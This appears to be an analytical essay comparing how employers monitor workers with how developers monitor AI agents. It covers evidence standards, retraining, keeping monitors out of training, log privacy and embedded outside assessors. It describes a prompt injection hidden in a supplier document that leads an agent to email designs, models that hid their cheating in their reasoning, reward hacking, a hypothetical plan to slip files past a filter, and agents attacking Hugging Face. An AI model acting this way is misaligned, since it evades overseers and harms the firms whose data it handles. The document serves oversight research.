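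A plausible warning that the engineer or the agent is about to do something irreversible should be enough to justify pausing the action, because a pause requires no conclusion about intention. Developers have more options than employers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes safeguards that block a suspicious output, roll it back or resample it, which means making the model produce another. Employers have no equivalent of resampling. The engineer is entitled to know why her message is being held and to have the matter settled quickly, because a hold that lasts for weeks starts to look like a suspension.

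The main limit on investigating an AI agent is reviewers' time, since they can read only a tiny share of the transcripts that monitors flag. Investigating a worker exposes her correspondence and may damage her reputation even if it clears her, so it should require a reasonable suspicion based on something she did rather than on a high resentment score.

The standards for workers and AI agents differ most on penalties. Before an employer disciplines a worker, it should have proof of an act from a source other than the monitor and hear her answer. Similarly, when the US Employee Polygraph Protection Act allows a firm to test an employee it suspects, the firm may not dismiss her over the result without additional supporting evidence. Taking away an AI agent's access to email is a precaution rather than a punishment, so it requires only evidence that the agent is likely to misuse the access,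 on purpose or by mistake. Restricting a worker on a prediction alone would be unfair, because she may still decide against the predicted act.

Retraining has no real equivalent for workers. A firm can send the engineer on a confidentiality course, but she can sit through it and still disagree. Retraining changes an AI agent's dispositions in every later session, so the developer should first confirm the behaviour, reproduce it and understand its cause. The number of sessions affected does not in itself mean that stronger evidence is needed, because a correct fix also helps in all of them. The particular danger is that a misguided training penalty can make the agent's reasoning less informative, which takes away the developer's best means of noticing the mistake.

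### The confidential files: an illustration

The following facts are invented, to illustrate how these standards might work in the case of the copied designs.

| Response | The engineer | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Software records that she copied the folder at 21:40 and addressed it to someone outside the firm | Software records the same actions, the agent's reasoning and the monitor's score |
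| Second check | The address is not in the firm's directory | The address is not in the directory, and the agent's reasoning refers to "the address in the brief" |
| Pause | The mail system holds the message and tells her why | The mail system holds the message, and the agent continues with other work |
| Investigation | The legal department has a new patent lawyer whose address differs by one letter. She says she mistyped it, and the lawyer confirms he was expecting the files | The brief is a supplier's document with a hidden line telling AI systems to send designs to that address. In 100 reruns the agent drafts the message 70 times, and without the line it never does |
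| Penalty or restriction | None. She corrects the address | The agent loses permission to send attachments outside the firm |
| Retraining | None | The developer writes new training examples with hidden instructions in documents, and does not use the monitor's score as a reward |

Neither the engineer nor the agent meant to leak anything. That is enough to close the engineer's case, and the firm should delete the record of suspicion. Intent matters little in the agent's case, because an agent that sends designs to a stranger in 70% of such sessions is dangerous whatever it intends.

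If the investigators had instead found a message in which the engineer offered to sell the designs to a competitor, the firm could discipline her based on that message and the draft, after hearing her side. It would not need her pulse or a mood score. If they had found only that she disliked her manager and was applying for other jobs, the firm would have no grounds to penalize her, even if this closely fitted a profile of people who leak.

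If the agent's reasoning had contained a plan to rename the files to get them past a filter, the firm would have reason to restrict every agent running on the same model. A similar plan by the engineer would not justify restricting her colleagues.

### Keeping the monitor out of training

In March 2025 OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on chains of thought. A stricter version of this advice is that a monitor used for detection should not influence training at all. One reason is that, in experiments, models penalized for incriminating reasoning kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Another is that, even if this never happens again, a fall in warnings can mean either less misconduct or less detection, as can a fall in whistleblowing reports.

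Suppose a model cheats in 100 sessions and the monitor catches 90 of them. The developer then trains the model against the monitor and afterwards sees 9 warnings. The model may now cheat in only 10 sessions, with the monitor still catching 90% of them, or it may still cheat in 100, with the monitor catching 9%. Both cases produce 9 warnings, so the developer can no longer use the monitor to tell whether the training worked.

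The rule has a drawback. If an agent cheats on 5% of its coding tasks in a way that only its chain of thought reveals, and the program that scores its work gives cheating full marks, training will make cheating more common. A developer that sees the warnings and doesn't change the training is knowingly rewarding misconduct.

The developer can usually do better by using the warnings to find the flaw in the task and repair it, so that cheating no longer passes. This removes the reward for all the cheating, including what the monitor missed. Discarding the flagged attempts is much closer to breaking the rule, even though it looks just as harmless, because the model keeps learning from the cheating that escaped the monitor. Where a flaw is hard to repair, a developer could train against one monitor and use another only for measurement, provided the second relies on different evidence.

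An absolute ban therefore seems too strong, particularly since Cundy and Gleave found that training with a very accurate lie detector could make models honest. But a developer that makes an exception should have a way to count misconduct without relying on the monitor, and should disclose the exception publicly.

Most of what is known about developers' compliance comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI accidentally graded its models' reasoning, and Anthropic disclosed a similar lapse. An outsider could hardly have discovered either. Davies and Bearman scored 21 things that developers might disclose about monitorability. They gave training pressure on the chain of thought 5 out of 5 for informativeness but 1 out of 5 for how well a third party could verify it. They call this pressure the best-documented cause of obfuscation, but left it out of their recommendations, partly because training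 methods are commercially sensitive.

They suggest comparing a model's faithfulness scores from before and after the later stages of training, which would give some indication of how training changed the model without revealing the company's methods. A fall in the scores would be a reason to ask questions, but it would not prove that anyone had broken the rule, because models can become harder to monitor even when training does not penalize their reasoning.

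### The people in an agent's logs

Suppose the engineer asks the firm's agent to make a complaint about her manager sound less angry. Her request, the complaint and the agent's reasoning about both are now in a log that the security staff keep to catch misbehaving agents. The log may well contain more about her state of mind than the firm could lawfully have collected by asking her, even though nobody set out to monitor her.

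*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines how the records that organisations keep to make algorithms accountable also change the organisations. It adapts Philip Agre's observation in the 1990s that firms reorganise work so that computers can track it, and that workers then adjust to the tracking. Some of the records come from a system, such as logs of what it did, and others are about the people who chose, tested and supervised it. The paper's survey of 100 practitioners found widespread record-keeping and evidence that employees resist some of it. The survey shows that this resistance exists, but a sample of 100 is weak evidence of how common it is.

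Records kept to check human oversight can stop being useful for that purpose if they are also used against staff. Suppose a firm has an AI agent that needs human approval for risky actions, and it records how long each employee takes to approve an action so that it can tell whether people are really supervising the agent. A manager notices that one engineer takes four seconds on average while her colleague takes forty, and mentions this in the engineer's appraisal. Soon everybody waits half a minute before clicking, and the firm can no longer tell from the log who is paying attention.

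The obvious remedy is to limit what the findings may be used for. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. A firm could, for example, bar the use of records kept for overseeing AI agents in staff appraisals. Accidental discoveries are harder to handle. A firm whose monitor is looking for leaks should obviously act if it finds a credible threat to someone's life, but should ignore an employee's remark about joining a union. For suspected theft or fraud, a reasonable test is whether the firm already had, or could have obtained, independent grounds to look at that employee's messages. Without such a test, firms could use any agent to get around the limits on reading employees' mail.

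Limits on retention are harder to set, because investigators often don't know what they need until later. If OpenAI had deleted all logs after 30 days, it would have lost the earliest notes between its agents before connecting them to the attack on Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act will require firms to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, subject to data protection law. Agents in a sandboxed test have no colleagues and usually no users, so a developer can keep their logs for a long time without exposing many people. Logs of an agent that handles employees' mail should be deleted much sooner, except for sessions that are part of an open investigation.

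A firm can also limit access without weakening the monitor. The program that reads the engineer's session can return only a score and the few lines that support it, with names removed until an investigator has a reason to restore them. Personnel managers should have no access, and the system should record who opens a log.

### Contesting a finding

A worker can contest a finding only if she knows about it, can see the evidence and can put her case to someone with the power to change the result. The GDPR gives her some of these protections. When it lets a firm make a significant decision about her by software alone, on the basis of a contract or her consent, she can give her view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A manager who merely approves whatever the software recommends should not count as human intervention.

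Findings about inner states are unusually hard to contest. If the firm accuses the engineer of sending designs to a competitor, she can produce the lawyer's address, but she has no such evidence against an accusation of resentment, and an angry denial may even seem to confirm it. An employer should therefore restate any finding it means to act on as a claim about conduct. An employer that cannot do this probably has too little to act on.

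Workers also need to know something about how the monitor works. Chappidi and colleagues note that records about a monitoring algorithm may help employees learn which measures and thresholds it uses. An employee who knows the threshold can show that the software misapplied it, but she can also stay just below it. Once the system has made a finding about her, telling her how it reached that finding is a fair compromise, because the explanation helps her far more than it helps someone planning a leak.

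No one appeals a monitor's findings on behalf of an AI agent, and for current models that seems acceptable. Someone must still look for innocent explanations for the findings to be accurate. In the illustration, this meant rerunning the agent without the hidden line. If the agent's log implicates a person, that person should have the same rights as someone a monitor flagged directly.

### Disclosures about the monitor

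When a developer says its monitors work, outsiders are in a position rather like the engineer's, because the evidence belongs to the other side. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers make five disclosures, one for each of their conditions for useful monitoring. Giving qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning comes first because they cannot check the figures in the other disclosures without the text from which the developer calculated them.

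Davies and Bearman then audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. They rated all three as fully disclosing how much the reasoning helps the monitor and partially disclosing everything else. But the companies' methods differed greatly, so a reader cannot use the published figures to decide whose models are easiest to monitor. A common standard would help, and it might also reassure each company that its competitors were accepting the same burdens to keep their models readable. However, developers may learn to do well on whatever test the standard prescribes. Davies and Bearman therefore specify what to report but not which test to use, which makes both gaming and comparison harder.

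The five disclosures also leave out what went wrong in July. OpenAI could have published excellent figures on all five while leaving the agents that attacked Hugging Face unmonitored. Davies and Bearman exclude from their work the question of whether a monitor covers all the relevant traffic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that risk depends as much on a company's procedures, including how it responds to worrying behaviour, as on the model. Only someone inside the company can see these procedures.

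### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions instead. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

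*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers must therefore largely take METR's word for its conclusions. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. The two reports had different subjects, and research methods are probably more valuable secrets than the material in the earlier report, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic has become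 less open.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR, an outside assessor, is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. However, it is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, although AI companies do give it free access to their models. Gyges is right that METR has nothing like the power of a bank regulator. But an assessor can still influence a company that cares about its reputation if it can say publicly what the company refused to share.

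OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access to a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, is not comparable to an employee's access. Transluce takes no payment. It can request more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse, and it will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

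Two of the other assessments directly concern monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their overseers and whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. Apollo will have access to records of interventions in training, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). This access should let Apollo check at least part of what developers have so far only self-reported. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors may have missed.

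OpenAI's outside assessors face considerable limits on what they can publish. OpenAI sees Transluce's report before release and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Apollo's terms do not allow a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to attest. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's general principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use. But a company under assessment can read and respond to the findings in advance, which most employees cannot expect when software scores their messages.

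The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders know least about these models, and some of the worst risks may arise during internal use. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will at least read them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. An early warning did not stop the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and the terms Transluce has published do not require the committee to act on the findings.
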